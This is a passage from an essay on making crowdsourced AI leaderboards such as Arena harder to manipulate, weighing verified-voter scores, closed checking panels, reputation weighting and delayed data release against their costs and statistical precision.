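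That calculation assumes the people who stay have the same tastes and ask the same questions as those who leave. If privacy-conscious visitors leave, for example, the site may lose most of its medical and legal questions, and more votes from the remaining visitors would not replace those questions.

Arena could measure this with a randomised trial. It could ask one visitor in ten to log in before voting, then compare the two groups' prompts, number of votes and preferences between the same models. A few planted errors would show whether the people who logged in also judged more carefully. Arena has already run a similar experiment, turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons.

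The same trial could test longer forms. HUMAINE's participants answered all five questions because Prolific was paying them, and unpaid visitors might not. The extra questions also aren't always informative. Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which model was better overall.

### Between open and closed

An open platform could keep everyone's votes but publish a second score from verified voters. If 5% of a model's 50,000 votes came from verified people, that score would have a margin of error of about 14 points. This is precise enough to reveal a large attack, but not to determine which model ranks first when the top scores are close. The two scores could also differ because verified voters have different preferences, so the platform would need to look for models with unusually large gaps.

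Giving more weight to voters with a good record seems less promising. Most people don't vote often enough to build one. On Showdown, people who voted fewer than 20 times cast 95.3% of the votes, so requiring 20 votes before trusting anyone would exclude nearly all of the data. Weighting voters by how often they agree with others would also penalise people with unusual but sincere preferences. Attackers could earn a good record by voting honestly until their chosen model appeared.

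A small closed panel could instead check the open platform's most important results. Its members would judge a random sample of the prompts and answers that the public judged. With 1,000 panel votes on a pair of models, an organiser would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 31-point difference from the public result. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 9,500 votes, which would cost roughly £21,000 at HUMAINE's rates. A company with Arena's revenue could afford that, at least for the top few models. The panel would also need time and tools to check facts, or it might miss the same errors as the public.

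Delaying the release of data can make it harder for developers to train for the test. Scale AI waits at least 60 days before giving outsiders data similar to Showdown's, and never releases the votes behind the rankings. The delay helps only if prompts change enough in that time, and it doesn't stop developers from seeing prompts sent directly to their own models. Without the votes, nobody outside Scale AI can reproduce the rankings.

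Arena could release all of its votes after a similar delay, with personal information removed, and make developers of unreleased models wait just as long for their conversation data. Developers would lose some early feedback, but they would no longer have a head start over the researchers who check the leaderboard.
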